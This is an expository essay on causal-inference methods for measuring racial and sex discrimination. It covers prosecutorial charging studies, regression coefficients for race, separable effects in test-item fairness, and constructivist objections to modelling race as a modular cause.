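*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) argues that a study of a later decision can still be valid when earlier decisions determined who is in the data. Its example is a prosecutor who reads the file of someone the police have arrested and decides whether to bring charges. The treatment is the race the prosecutor perceives, so under Greiner and Rubin's timing rule even a biased arrest is not a post-treatment variable, because it happens before the prosecutor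 perceives race.

Let Z be the race the prosecutor perceives, X the contents of the file, and M = 1 an arrest. Y(z, 1) is the charging decision for an arrested person whom the prosecutor perceives as being of race z. The estimand is the average of Y(Black, 1) − Y(white, 1) among the people the police actually arrested. Records can reveal it under a condition called subset ignorability:

Y(z, 1) is independent of Z, given X, among people with M = 1

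The assumption is that if a prosecutor perceived all arrested people with identical files as being of the same race, those now perceived as one race and those now perceived as the other would receive the same treatment on average. There must also be people of both races with each kind of file.

Suppose police send the prosecutor 20 white and 20 Black people with strong evidence against them, plus 5 white and 40 Black people with weak evidence. The prosecutor ignores race and charges 90% of the strong cases and 20% of the weak ones. Overall, 76% of the white people and 43% of the Black people are charged, which looks like leniency towards Black people. Comparing cases of equal strength correctly shows no difference. The analyst doesn't need to know why the police arrested so many Black people on weak evidence, as long as the case file contains everything the prosecutor relied on.

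Gaebler and colleagues confirmed this with simulations in which both the police and the prosecutors discriminated. When the analyst had the arrest report, the estimates were accurate no matter how biased the arrests were. Without the report, the estimates understated the prosecutors' discrimination.

They then studied felony arrests from 2013 to 2019 in a large American county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the 14,686 Black people and 50% of the 11,232 non-Hispanic white people. Holding fixed recorded features of the case, such as the alleged offence and criminal history, they estimated that being Black lowered the chance of a charge by 0.8 percentage points, which is compatible with no effect. Being male raised it by 2.5 points.

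The data lacked some of what prosecutors see, including forensic evidence. An omitted factor as informative as criminal history would not have changed the sign of either estimate. One as informative as everything recorded except the alleged offence could have raised the effect of being Black above 13 points. Gaebler and colleagues read the results as evidence of limited discrimination in charging, which is reasonable if the data omitted nothing that informative.

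The estimate excludes what happened before the charging decision. If officers describe the same conduct more harshly when the suspect is Black, and the prosecutor believes their reports, the prosecutor's decisions will appear fair. Equal charging rates can also leave an unequal burden. Prosecutors charged Black and white people arrested for drug possession at nearly the same rate, yet 62% of those charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's residents. In *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also question whether a prosecutor's perception of race is separate from the other information in the file.

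### Is subset ignorability a coincidence?

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo replied in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020) that subset ignorability holds in studies of police force only on a "knife-edge", where different biases cancel exactly. In the first town, if everyone the police stopped had been white and still been stopped, the police would have used force on 23% of those who are actually Black and 50% of those who are actually white, so the condition fails. With no stops that happen only to white people, it could hold only if the police were as violent towards jaywalkers as towards dangerous people. Even an experiment that randomized whom the police encounter would not guarantee it, since the police would still choose whom to stop.

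Gaebler and colleagues prove that subset ignorability can hold in a model where a hidden factor affects both arrest and charging and one of the strong assumptions in the policing paper fails. But the numbers in their proof are finely tuned. The hidden factor has four equally likely values, only one of which ever leads to a charge, and the arrest probabilities are set so that people with that value make up exactly half of those arrested in each race. Lowering one of the white arrest probabilities from 0.5 to 0.4 would make the shares unequal. The proof is correct, but its model is an example of what Knox and colleagues mean by a knife-edge.

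In the charging study, subset ignorability doesn't depend on such luck. Knox and colleagues list cases in which it holds automatically, including those where hidden factors influence the earlier decision but not the later one. An officer's mood can affect an arrest, but it can affect the charging decision only through the file. If the analyst has the whole file, subset ignorability follows from the way the two decisions are made.

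When the same officer decides whether to stop someone and then whether to use force, the officer's mood can affect both decisions. A draft that Knox and colleagues quote had treated how many people make the decisions as unimportant to the formal results. The later version concedes that discrimination in an officer's use of force is challenging to measure, because it is hard to imagine changing the civilian's race after the encounter has begun. The two sides therefore disagree much less about actual cases than their titles suggest.

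### The dispute in arrows and in potential outcomes

For a single officer, Knox and colleagues draw this graph, where U is a hidden factor such as suspicion:

A → M, A → Y, M → Y, U → M, U → Y

The stop is a collider, a variable with arrows coming in from two others. Race and U may be unrelated among everyone the police see, but they become related among the people the police stop. In the town, U is dangerous behaviour, which is equally common in both races, but 100% of the white people in the records had behaved dangerously and only 33% of the Black people had. Because U also affects force, this difference distorts the comparison of force between the races.

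For the prosecutor, the graph needs two variables for perceived race, A for the officer and Z for the prosecutor. It also needs the report, R:

A → M, U → M, A → R, U → R, A → Z, R → Y, Z → Y

This graph leaves out criminal history and the common causes behind it. Arrest still links A with U, but U can affect charging only through R, and the analyst can hold R fixed. If the officer also telephoned the prosecutor, there would be an arrow from U to Y, and holding R fixed would no longer be enough. Someone who knows how prosecutors work can judge the likelihood of such a call much more easily than an independence claim about Y(z, 1).

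The graph is less helpful in specifying the question, since all four estimands in the first town belong to the same graph. When race is a single variable, the do-operator alone can't express the effect among people the police actually stopped, because do(A = 0) would change who gets stopped. Expressing that effect requires counterfactuals, which Pearl's framework also provides. When perceptions of race are separate variables, as Gaebler and colleagues point out, the prosecutor's effect is E[Y | do(Z = Black), M = 1] − E[Y | do(Z = white), M = 1].

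Potential outcomes make the question explicit. For a Black jaywalker in the town, M(1) = 1 and M(0) = 0. The total effect compares Y(1, M(1)) with Y(0, M(0)), where he is white and the police don't stop him. The direct effect compares Y(1, 1) with Y(0, 1), where he is white but the police stop him anyway. The assumption that no stops happen only to white people is M(1) ≥ M(0), which the arrows in a causal graph can't express. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) uses this notation for the same policing example and notes that, under this assumption, the records of white stops show how often police use force on white people whom they would stop whatever their race.

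Both sides use both notations. Knox and colleagues draw graphs and define their estimands with potential outcomes. Gaebler and colleagues prove their theorem with potential outcomes and run their simulation on a structural causal model. Given the full table for the first town, both sides would calculate the same four numbers. Gaebler and colleagues also prove that the assumptions in the policing paper, including the ones it calls implausible, are together enough to identify the direct effect among stops, as that paper had suggested. They note that their estimand has the same formula as that direct effect, except that z refers to the second decision-maker's perception. The two sides differ on when race changes and on whether anything unrecorded influences both decisions.

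The choice of when race changes also determines which discrimination counts as part of the effect. Gaebler and colleagues observe that the total effect among people the police have stopped becomes an effect among a selected group if the starting point moves back to when the police first saw them. Starting at the sighting still leaves selection, because the people officers see depend on where they patrol. If patrols in the first town passed each Black resident twice for every time they passed a white one, the police would still use force 14 times per 100 sightings of Black people and 10 times per 100 sightings of white people. Per 100 residents of each race, the figures would be 28 and 10.

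## Can a disparity be studied by changing something other than race?

A council that wants to narrow the town's gap of 18 uses of force per 100 residents can ask what would happen if patrols passed everyone equally often. The rates would then be 14 and 10, so the gap would fall from 18 to 4. The council doesn't need to know what would happen if a resident's race were different. Holland would accept patrol routes as a treatment, because somebody decides them.

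Tyler VanderWeele and the epidemiologist Whitney Robinson (2014) applied this idea to the coefficient for race in a regression, which Holland had said should not be read as an effect. They offered two causal interpretations of the coefficient, only one of which requires imagining a change in a person's race.

### What race stands for in a regression

VanderWeele and Robinson begin with a diagram that replaces the single variable "race" with a person's skin colour, the parents' skin colour and the person's genetic background. They add cultural context when they discuss race as a whole. The diagram also includes the socioeconomic status of the family and the neighbourhood into which the person was born. An earlier version of the article, *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions adjusting for confounding* (2013), refers to skin colour, while the published article refers to "physical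 phenotype" and gives skin colour as an example.

A newborn's skin colour can't have caused its family's income before the birth. The two are related because of history, which in the United States includes slavery and segregation. History shaped families' skin colour, how much money they have and where they live, and money and neighbourhood affect the child's health. In a causal graph, history opens a path between race and health that doesn't start from the child's race. Holding family and neighbourhood status fixed blocks this path.

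On the strong reading, the coefficient that remains is the joint effect of changing skin colour, parents' skin colour, genes and cultural context. VanderWeele and Robinson call this reading stronger because it assumes more. We have to be able to imagine changing each of these things while a child's family income and street stay the same, and the analyst must have adjusted for everything else that links the four to the outcome. Because the four change together, we can't tell from the coefficient whether doctors were treating Black patients worse or a gene was raising their risk.

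On the weak reading, the coefficient is the disparity that would remain if an intervention gave Black children the same distribution of family and neighbourhood status as white children. The intervention changes status, not race, so status needs a well-defined effect, and race only defines the two groups being compared.

### One gap, several coefficients

The meaning of the coefficient depends on what else is in the regression. In an invented example, Black adults in a city have blood pressure 9 points higher than white adults on average, and grew up with 2 more units of deprivation. Each unit of childhood deprivation raises blood pressure by 1 point directly and also adds half a unit of deprivation in adulthood. Black adults also have 1 more unit of adult deprivation than white adults from equally deprived childhoods, perhaps because employers discriminate. Each unit of adult deprivation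 raises blood pressure by 2 points. The remaining 3 points of the difference come from other causes.

| Variables the analyst holds fixed | Coefficient for race | Reading that leaves race alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | The whole disparity |
| Childhood deprivation | 5 | What would remain if childhoods were equal |
| Childhood and adult deprivation | 3 | What would remain if adult circumstances were equal too |

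Researchers have published numbers of all three kinds as "the effect of race". An analyst who holds only adult deprivation fixed gets a number that matches none of the three, because childhood deprivation affects both adult deprivation and blood pressure and so confounds the comparison.

*Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* makes a similar distinction by timing. Socioeconomic position at birth can confound the effect of race, while position in adulthood, which studies usually measure, is more plausibly a mediator. The review cites an argument by the epidemiologists Jay Kaufman and Richard Cooper that in a racially stratified society all of a person's measured social status comes after race, so adjusting for it controls for too much. The weak reading avoids this objection as long as the analyst reports the 3 as what would remain after two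 equalising programmes, not as the total harm of being Black in that city.

The journal *Epidemiology* printed VanderWeele and Robinson's article with commentaries by Kaufman and by Glymour and Glymour, who defended race as a cause. In *Rejoinder*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) restated their two aims. They had wanted to show how to read these regressions causally without imagining interventions that alter race, and how the reading depends on whether the analyst controls for status early or later in life. The first aim removes most of the disagreement with Glymour and Glymour, because the weak reading is available whether or not race is a cause. Their disagreement matters only for the strong reading, which VanderWeele and Robinson think requires the components of race to be hypothetically manipulable, while Glymour and Glymour think a cause needn't be manipulable.

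Kaufman, Cooper and McGee (1997) had warned much earlier, in *Socioeconomic Status and Health in Blacks and Whites*, that adjusting for socioeconomic status in such regressions usually leaves some confounding. If a survey records income in broad bands, for example, Black families may be nearer the bottom of each band than white families. Suppose the records in the invented city capture only half of the difference in childhood deprivation. Adjustment then removes about 2 points instead of 4, leaving a coefficient of 7 instead of 5. A researcher might wrongly report that equalising childhoods would leave a gap of 7 or, worse, mistake the extra 2 points for a biological difference.

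Kaufman also warns of the opposite mistake. In *Jay S. Kaufman on The Race Variable*, a blog post about his book, he says adjustment can shrink a real disparity to a fraction of its size, or even reverse it, so that a group looks better off when it is worse off. Adjusting the regression would not change the actual 9-point disparity in the invented city.

### Giving women men's share of degrees

Suppose a scholarship scheme gives women who apply to the invented firm the same share of technical degrees as men who apply, and the firm keeps treating applicants as it does now. As with Pearl's school reform, women's hiring rate rises from 0.16 to 0.22, which reduces the gap by 0.06 and leaves a gap of 0.16.

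The natural effects require more assumptions because they give each woman the degree status she would have had as a man. The scholarship scheme only has to give degrees to enough women, regardless of which of them would have earned one as a man. The calculation doesn't use Y(0) for any woman, so it avoids both the cross-world assumption and Holland's problem with identity. We also don't need to assume that sex is as good as randomly assigned.

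The calculation still assumes that no hidden factor influences both the degree and hiring among women. If women with the degree have a hiring rate 0.2 higher in the firm's records, but half of that difference is due to talent, the extra degrees raise women's hiring rate by only 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, to 0.19, and the gap is still 0.19. The calculation also assumes that the scheme doesn't change what the degree is worth. If the firm values the degree because it is rare among women, doubling the share of women who have it will do less than predicted. Finally, there must be people of both sexes with and without the degree. The same requirement is a serious restriction for race and neighbourhood, because a segregated city may have hardly any white children in its poorest districts, and a regression estimate of how they would fare there would be an extrapolation.

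A regression coefficient also only approximates the remaining gap. If half the applicants are women, an ordinary regression of hiring on sex and degree gives −0.144 for sex, while the remaining gap is −0.16. They differ because the regression assumes that the degree helps both sexes equally, and at this firm it helps men more.

The treatment may also be vague. A degree is fairly specific, but "socioeconomic status" covers income, wealth, schooling and occupation, and a cash grant to a poor family doesn't give its children the childhood they would have had in a rich one. Rubin's complaint about converting a girl into a boy applies here in a milder form, and the remedy is again to specify what the programme would do.

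### Deciding what to equalise

The analyst has to define the disparity before equalising anything. *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* discusses a trial of ways to control high blood pressure. Black participants are often younger than white ones, and younger adults are more likely to get their blood pressure under control, so a raw comparison could hide barriers that Black participants face. The researchers may therefore prefer to compare people of similar ages, without proposing to change anyone's age, because they think fairness concerns people of the same age. Another researcher could disagree about what is fair while accepting all the data.

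The choice can be harder when the variable is somebody's judgment. *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals* looks at grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, where a review panel discusses only some proposals. The study considers hypothetical interventions that equalise the attributes of Black and white applicants, including career stage, scientific area and the reviewers' preliminary scores. The share of experienced investigators was 15.7 percentage points higher among white applicants, who also tended to get better scores. Equalising scores is very different from equalising career stage, because reviewers give the scores after they receive the application. If the reviewers are biased, equalising their scores would correct that bias along with any difference in the quality of the proposals, but the calculation would be the same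 if they weren't biased.

### How much would ending discrimination help?

Researchers can also consider changing racial discrimination itself, rather than education or income. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* observes that an effect of race seems easier to conceive when race stands for the experience of discrimination, but that some authors find "discrimination" ambiguous too. An Australian study illustrates both points.

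Priest, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *To what extent could eliminating racial discrimination reduce inequities in mental health*, compared Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children with children of Anglo-European background. They treated Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander status as a proxy for exposure to structural racism (racism built into laws and institutions), not as a biological trait. They asked how much the gaps in mental health and sleep would shrink if these children experienced no racial discrimination from other people.

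Priest and colleagues used two surveys. Speak Out Against Racism covered pupils aged 10 to 15 in 2017, of whom 409 were Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander and 2,409 were Anglo-European. The Longitudinal Study of Australian Children collected data on discrimination at age 12 or 13 and on health two years later, for 417 and 8,210 children from those groups respectively. Structural racism affects socioeconomic position, which may in turn influence both discrimination and health. Natural effects can't be estimated in that situation without further assumptions, so the researchers used interventional effects, which describe the result of a trial that somebody could run in principle. They fitted regressions for socioeconomic position, discrimination and health, set discrimination to zero for the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children, and predicted how many would still have health problems.

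| Survey and outcome | Gap, in percentage points | Reduction from ending discrimination (95% interval) | Gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak Out Against Racism, mental health | 26.4 | 11.2 (5.6 to 16.8) | 15.2 |
| Speak Out Against Racism, sleep | 9.7 | 4.7 (2.7 to 9.2) | 5.0 |
| Longitudinal Study, mental health | 21.5 | 5.5 (−0.1 to 11.1) | 16.0 |
| Longitudinal Study, sleep | 6.1 | 0.1 (−4.7 to 4.9) | 6.0 |

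Ending discrimination would remove 42% of the mental-health gap according to one survey and 26% according to the other. For the sleep gap, the figures are 49% and 2%.

Part of the difference probably comes from the questions. Speak Out Against Racism asked pupils about twelve items and counted anyone who had experienced at least one, which came to 50% of the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children. The Longitudinal Study asked three yes-or-no questions about the previous six months and found 26%. Priest and colleagues think that both surveys missed some discrimination, so the true benefit is likely to be larger. But Speak Out Against Racism recorded discrimination and health at the same time, so we can't rule out that unhappy children remember or report more bad treatment, which would exaggerate the benefit. The Longitudinal Study handles the order of events better but has far less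 data. Only 143 of its Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children answered the question about sleep, and 20 of them reported problems. The researchers filled in the missing answers statistically. The estimate for sleep was 0.1, with an interval from −4.7 to 4.9, which is too wide to be informative.

The mental-health gap also depends on the score at which a child is counted as having problems. Both surveys used a questionnaire with scores up to 40. Priest and colleagues set the threshold at 16 for Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander children and 20 for Anglo-European children, because the questionnaire doesn't work in the same way for the two groups. A single threshold would have given a different gap.

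The exact intervention matters even more. In Speak Out Against Racism, 28% of the Anglo-European children also reported racial discrimination, and the hypothetical programme left their exposure unchanged. Across both groups, children who reported discrimination were 2.19 times as likely to have mental-health problems as those who did not. If that ratio is causal, ending discrimination for everybody would cut the Anglo-European rate from 13.5% to about 10%, and the gap would shrink by roughly 8 points instead of 11. A programme that only equalised exposure, by bringing the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children's from 50% down to the 28% of their peers, would shrink the gap by about 5 points. "Eliminating discrimination" could therefore mean a reduction of 11 points or 8, depending on whether discrimination ends only for the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children or for everybody.

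Priest and colleagues suggest that without structural racism there would be no gap. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from their estimates. Their regressions leave 15 or 16 points of the mental-health gap unexplained by interpersonal discrimination, and don't identify what causes those points.

### Splitting the attribute into parts

The approaches so far change something that happens after race or sex. Another approach changes a part of the attribute itself. James Robins and Thomas Richardson proposed this idea in 2010 as a way to define direct and indirect effects that an experiment could measure. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (Suk and Lyu, 2026) applies it to attributes that nobody can assign.

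The standard example of separable effects is smoking. A cigarette has two components, nicotine and everything else in it. Suppose that one component affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, and that the other has no effect on blood pressure. In ordinary data, people get both components or neither, but a manufacturer could make a cigarette with only one. The separable direct effect is the effect of changing the component that doesn't affect blood pressure while holding the other fixed. The separable indirect effect is the effect of changing the component that raises blood pressure while holding the other fixed.

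For the invented firm, let S be the sex that an application signals and T be how teachers treated the applicant as a child, each coded 1 for female and 0 for male. In the records, S and T always agree. The firm hires women (S = T = 1) at a rate of 0.16 and men (S = T = 0) at a rate of 0.38. The records include no one with S = 1 and T = 0, which would be someone whom teachers treated as a boy and who applies as a woman. If T affects hiring only through the degree, S doesn't affect the degree, and nothing hidden influences both the degree and hiring, then 60% of such people get the degree and the firm treats them as women, so it hires them at the scholarship scheme's rate of 0.22. Changing S lowers the rate from 0.38 to 0.22, an effect of −0.16, and then changing T lowers it to 0.16, an effect of −0.06, for a total of −0.22.

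An experiment could show that this 0.22 is wrong. Researchers could persuade randomly chosen schools to treat girls as they treat boys, then years later randomise the names on applications. This would not require changing any pupil's sex. The assumption about T could easily fail, because teachers who encourage a girl may also give her confidence, which may help her at an interview whether or not she has the degree.

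### The basketball question

Suk and Lyu work on differential item functioning, which test developers use to find unfair questions. A question shows it when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering correctly:

P(Y = 1 | Θ = θ, A = a) ≠ P(Y = 1 | Θ = θ, A = a′)

Here Y = 1 means a correct answer, Θ is ability and A is the group. The developers usually estimate ability from other questions on the test that they believe are fair.

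One of Suk and Lyu's examples is an algebra question about basketball on the SAT, the American college admission test. According to a 1989 study by Rosser, the question had the largest gap between the sexes on the 1987 test, with about 27% more boys than girls answering it correctly. Test developers would suspect that girls knew less about basketball, rather than say that being a girl makes the question harder.

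Suk and Lyu turn this suspicion into an estimand. They separate out one component of gender, exposure to male-dominated sports (A_Y), which can affect the answer but has nothing to do with algebra. An experimenter could change it by giving some pupils a short lesson on the rules of basketball and others an irrelevant lesson. The question is unfair if pupils of equal algebra ability would do differently on it depending on which lesson they got. Suk and Lyu assume that boys and girls are equally good at algebra on average, so they need only this one component.

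Under their assumptions, the effect of exposure equals the difference between boys and girls of equal ability, adjusted for any confounders. A conventional analysis would already have computed this difference, but the assumptions also justify attributing it to basketball. That attribution requires that exposure matched gender exactly, which Suk and Lyu think was likely true in the 1980s, and that no other part of gender affects the answer except through ability.

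The first claim is hard to believe, since some American girls played basketball in the 1980s and some boys didn't. If exposure and gender did match exactly, a researcher can't use the test data to separate the effect of knowing basketball from that of, say, being put off by a sporting question. If they didn't match, the difference between boys and girls isn't the effect of exposure, and a researcher would do better to record who played. Suk and Lyu point out that when the components don't always occur together in the data, an analyst can treat each combination as a separate treatment. Running the experiment with the lessons seems best, and it would be cheap.

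When ability itself differs between groups, Suk and Lyu use two components. A 2019 algebra exam in New York included a question that pupils could solve only if they knew that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle three. Pupils still learning English may have been at a disadvantage with the words, but they may also have learned less algebra because the lessons were in English. Suk and Lyu count vocabulary as the unfair component and understanding of lessons as the other. An experimenter could change vocabulary with a short session on "bi-" and "tri-", and understanding by assigning a teacher who speaks the pupil's first language. Suk and Lyu treat family status and immigration status as confounders.

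Suk and Lyu tested the method on data from 2,200 American adults who took a 12-question mathematics test. Two questions used words for numbers, such as "quarter" and "dozen". After adjusting for income, college education and estimated ability, they found that vocabulary affected the answers to both (p = 0.003 and 0.012). Two conventional methods had flagged the same questions. The main weakness is that they estimated ability from only the ten remaining questions. In their simulations, estimated ability worked about as well as true ability with 60 such questions, but the results diverged more with 30. If ten questions measure ability poorly, the apparent effect of vocabulary may reflect mathematical skill that the estimate missed. Kaufman and colleagues described the same problem for income. The result is therefore suggestive but not strong evidence that the words caused the errors.

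### What drops out when race isn't the cause

All these methods estimate what would happen if somebody changed a specific thing, which is usually what a government, school or test developer needs to know. But they don't answer some questions people ask about race and sex.

An intervention can reduce a gap without changing its cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. Scholarships would reduce the firm's gap by 0.06 whether women have fewer degrees because teachers steered them away or because they preferred other subjects. The remaining 0.16 includes the effects of whatever the scholarships wouldn't change, so it doesn't measure the firm's prejudice. Scholarships alone couldn't close the gap, because even if every woman had the degree, the firm would hire 30% of them, compared with the 38% of men it hires now.

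The methods also have little to offer the woman whom the firm rejected. She wants to know whether it would have hired her if she had been a man, but "what if more women had degrees?" is about a population and a different change. If she had no degree, a scholarship might have got her the job, yet the court in *Carson* would still ask about her sex. VanderWeele and Robinson didn't set out to answer her question, and a lawyer who used the gap that remains after such a change as proof of discrimination would be claiming more than they do.

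Race and sex remain part of the analysis. A researcher has to decide which differences between groups are worth equalising, and people usually care about the difference in childhood poverty because they think it has something to do with race. VanderWeele and Robinson attribute that link to history. Suk and Lyu need a closer link, because exposure to sport has to be part of gender, not just correlated with it. They defend this by appeal to constructivism and the "bundle of sticks", on which the social category of gender consists of roles, expectations and experiences, including exposure to sport. On that view, the basketball lesson changes part of gender, though it is less clear that one part can change while the others, and the meaning of the whole category, stay the same.

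## If race is socially constructed, can it be varied on its own?

Suk and Lyu's basketball lesson is supposed to change one part of gender and leave the others alone. Modularity requires that every variable in a structural causal model can be changed this way. Several philosophers and legal scholars think race and sex can't meet this requirement. Most of them are constructivists about race, who think social practices, not biology alone, create racial categories. In the United States, for example, slavery, segregation and immigration law turned certain physical features into marks of social rank.

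Milan Mossé, Kara Schechtman, Frederick Eberhardt and Thomas Icard set out the critics' argument in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* so that they can answer it. In outline:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if her race causes someone to treat her worse.
2. A causal model can include race as a cause only if race is modular.
3. Race consists partly of the traits and social patterns that such models list as its effects, such as poorer schooling or a higher risk of arrest.
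4. So race is not modular. (From 3.)
5. So no causal model can capture direct racial discrimination. (From 1, 2 and 4.)

Kohler-Hausmann's objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) differs from Holland's. Holland objected that nobody could have been of another race, and Kohler-Hausmann replies that there are workarounds for the practical side of that problem. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to see how New York treats a white man. Correspondence studies do much the same by changing names. Her objection would stand even if everybody could do what Murphy did. If signs of race shape how people read a person's other traits, then no two people are identical except for their race, and an experiment can't isolate the effect of race alone.

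### Parts and effects

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain the third premise with religion in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*. Suppose an analyst wants a causal graph that includes being Catholic, believing in the resurrection of Christ and going to Mass on Sunday. An arrow between being Catholic and the belief seems wrong in either direction, because the belief is part of what Catholicism is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call this relation between part and whole constitutive. It differs from causation because a cause comes before its effect, as a thrown rock comes before a broken window, while parts exist at the same time as the whole, as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule.

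They then imagine an analyst who uses the do-operator anyway, replacing Sunday Mass with a Saturday synagogue service for every Catholic. In a modular model, "Catholic" would keep its current meaning and all its other effects, which is hard to believe.

They think models of sex make this mistake. The usual graph for Berkeley has two equations, one for the department a person chooses and one for admission:

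D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

Modularity allows an analyst to change f, so that women apply to mathematics as often as men, while g stays the same. But on their view, part of what it now means to be a woman is that people don't expect her to do mathematics. If women applied as often as men, the committee would be judging them in a world where "woman" meant something else, so there would be no reason to expect g to stay the same.

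Suppose a scholarship scheme made women as likely as men to have degrees. If the invented firm's behaviour stayed the same, its hiring rate for women would be 0.22. But suppose the firm discounts a woman's degree because it thinks of technical work as men's work, and stops doing so once half the graduates it sees are women. The rate would then be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, and the gap between men and women would be 0.04, not the 0.16 that the modular model predicts.

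This is a good objection to using the model to forecast large social changes, but it has less force against a claim about one applicant. If a single rejected woman had held the degree, the firm would still have thought of women as it does now. The natural direct effect of −0.16 averages over one-person changes like this, so it can still describe how the firm currently treats people. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such changes are easy to imagine, as when an employer learns that a particular Catholic never goes to Mass. But they answer that causal models are meant to reveal general relations between categories, and that one lapsed Catholic doesn't change what Catholicism is.

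That answer seems to conflate two things. To forecast the effects of the scholarship scheme, a modeller can add a variable for the share of graduates who are women, with an arrow from it to the value the firm puts on a woman's degree. Whether that arrow belongs in the model is an ordinary empirical question. So at least some of what the critics call constitutive can also be modelled causally, as feedback from a group's circumstances to other people's beliefs about it.

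### Earlobes and bunions

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also make a moral argument. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because her childhood bully had them. That is unfair, but most people wouldn't put it in the same class as rejecting women. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is because sex affects people's schooling, work and standing, and earlobes don't. If society began steering people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would start to look like discrimination. So the patterns that an analyst classifies as "indirect effects" give the direct effect its moral character, and it makes little sense to remove them in order to isolate discrimination.

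Kohler-Hausmann reaches the same conclusion from the law. American courts demand far stronger reasons from a state that classifies people by race than from one that classifies them by whether they have bunions. This would make no sense if discrimination were just treating people differently because of an irrelevant trait. She borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea of a thick ethical concept, such as chivalry, which both describes and evaluates and which only someone who knows the society can apply. She defines discrimination as an action that acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Applying this definition requires an account of what the category is in that society and a moral theory of what is fair given that account, and she deliberately supplies neither.

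The earlobe argument shows that measuring a direct effect can't tell us whether it is discrimination. It doesn't show that the effect lacks a definite size. An aversion to earlobes and an aversion to women could each lower an applicant's chances by 0.16, and a researcher could measure both in the same way. Kohler-Hausmann's treatment of correspondence studies fits this reading. She says the studies certainly can produce evidence of discrimination. In her view, they do so because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same reply, whatever their race, not because the studies isolate a pure effect of race.

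This matters most where people don't share such a belief. In Chicago, federal agents recruited people to rob drug houses that did not exist, and defendants argued that the agents had picked them by race. Experts for the two sides disagreed about whether the agents had passed over white people in a similar position. One side can always add another variable on which the groups differ, such as a criminal record or a home in a high-crime neighbourhood. Kohler-Hausmann objects that without a view of which differences may justify picking someone, the experts have no basis for deciding when to stop adding variables.

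### What does the prosecutor perceive?

Greiner and Rubin propose varying a decision-maker's belief about a person's race and leaving the person unchanged. In *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this does not avoid the problem, because researchers still have to say what the belief is about.

Their example is the charging study by Gaebler and colleagues. Let b and w stand for perceiving an arrested person as Black or white, and x for the rest of the file. The estimand is

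E[Y(b, x) − Y(w, x)]

On a thin view, b is a perception of skin colour or ancestry. On the thicker view that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann prefer, it is a bundle of associations, including the belief that Black people run a higher lifetime risk of arrest. On this view, x doesn't mean the same thing in both files. A prosecutor who reads "no prior arrests" may find it surprising in a Black defendant and unremarkable in a white one. Likewise, if both files give the place of arrest as Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the Black defendant fits the prosecutor's expectations and the white one does not. Giving both files the same x therefore makes the defendants differ in how well they fit those expectations. For this reason, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann rewrite the estimand with bx and wx in place of x, to show that each record belongs to a person of a particular race.

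Suppose police arrest white residents for one in ten of their minor offences and Black residents for one in five. Two prior arrests then suggest about 20 offences by a white suspect and about 10 by a Black one. A prosecutor who knows this and charges people according to their likely past conduct will charge white suspects more often than Black suspects with identical files. She is discriminating against white people if equal records deserve equal treatment, but not if equal conduct does. By the second standard, a colleague who goes strictly by the number of arrests is being harder on Black people. The charging data are the same whichever rule we adopt.

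Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also reject Gaebler and colleagues' distinction between discrimination by prosecutors and the accumulated effects of earlier discrimination. On the thick view, a prosecutor's idea of what it means to be Black comes partly from decades of biased arrests. Studying only arrested people therefore doesn't remove those earlier effects, because they still shape how the prosecutor sees each case.

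However, the rewritten formula doesn't change the estimate. Swapping the race on a file and leaving the text alone gives the same difference in charging rates under either notation. Greiner had already said that the value a decision-maker puts on a person's schooling may depend on race and belongs to the effect. The new formula does change how to interpret the estimate. Some researchers define discrimination as the effect of perceived race, agree that perceiving someone as Black brings with it beliefs about class and criminal records, and then try to remove the part of the effect that comes from those beliefs. By their own definition, this removes part of what they set out to measure. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suspect that they do it because they think employers or prosecutors may fairly act on such beliefs, or because they want to compare people whom they regard as similarly placed. Either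 reason would be a moral position, which the researchers seldom state.

The psychological evidence is less favourable to the stronger claim that perceiving race can't be separated from perceiving the rest of a situation. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite research in which people tended to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black, and less so when he was white. But to show this, an experiment has to present the same push by a Black person and by a white person. The researchers can therefore vary race while holding the push fixed, even though viewers don't perceive the two separately.

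### The "but-for" test and *Bostock*

The same difficulty reached the US Supreme Court in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of sex. The Court held that this ban also protects people from discrimination for being gay or transgender (Pandya and McCormick, *'Sex' and Religion after Bostock*).

The majority in *Bostock* relied on the but-for test, which treats something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The majority described the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Courts apply the test to car accidents, and they have applied it to sex since *Manhart*, a 1978 case about pensions.

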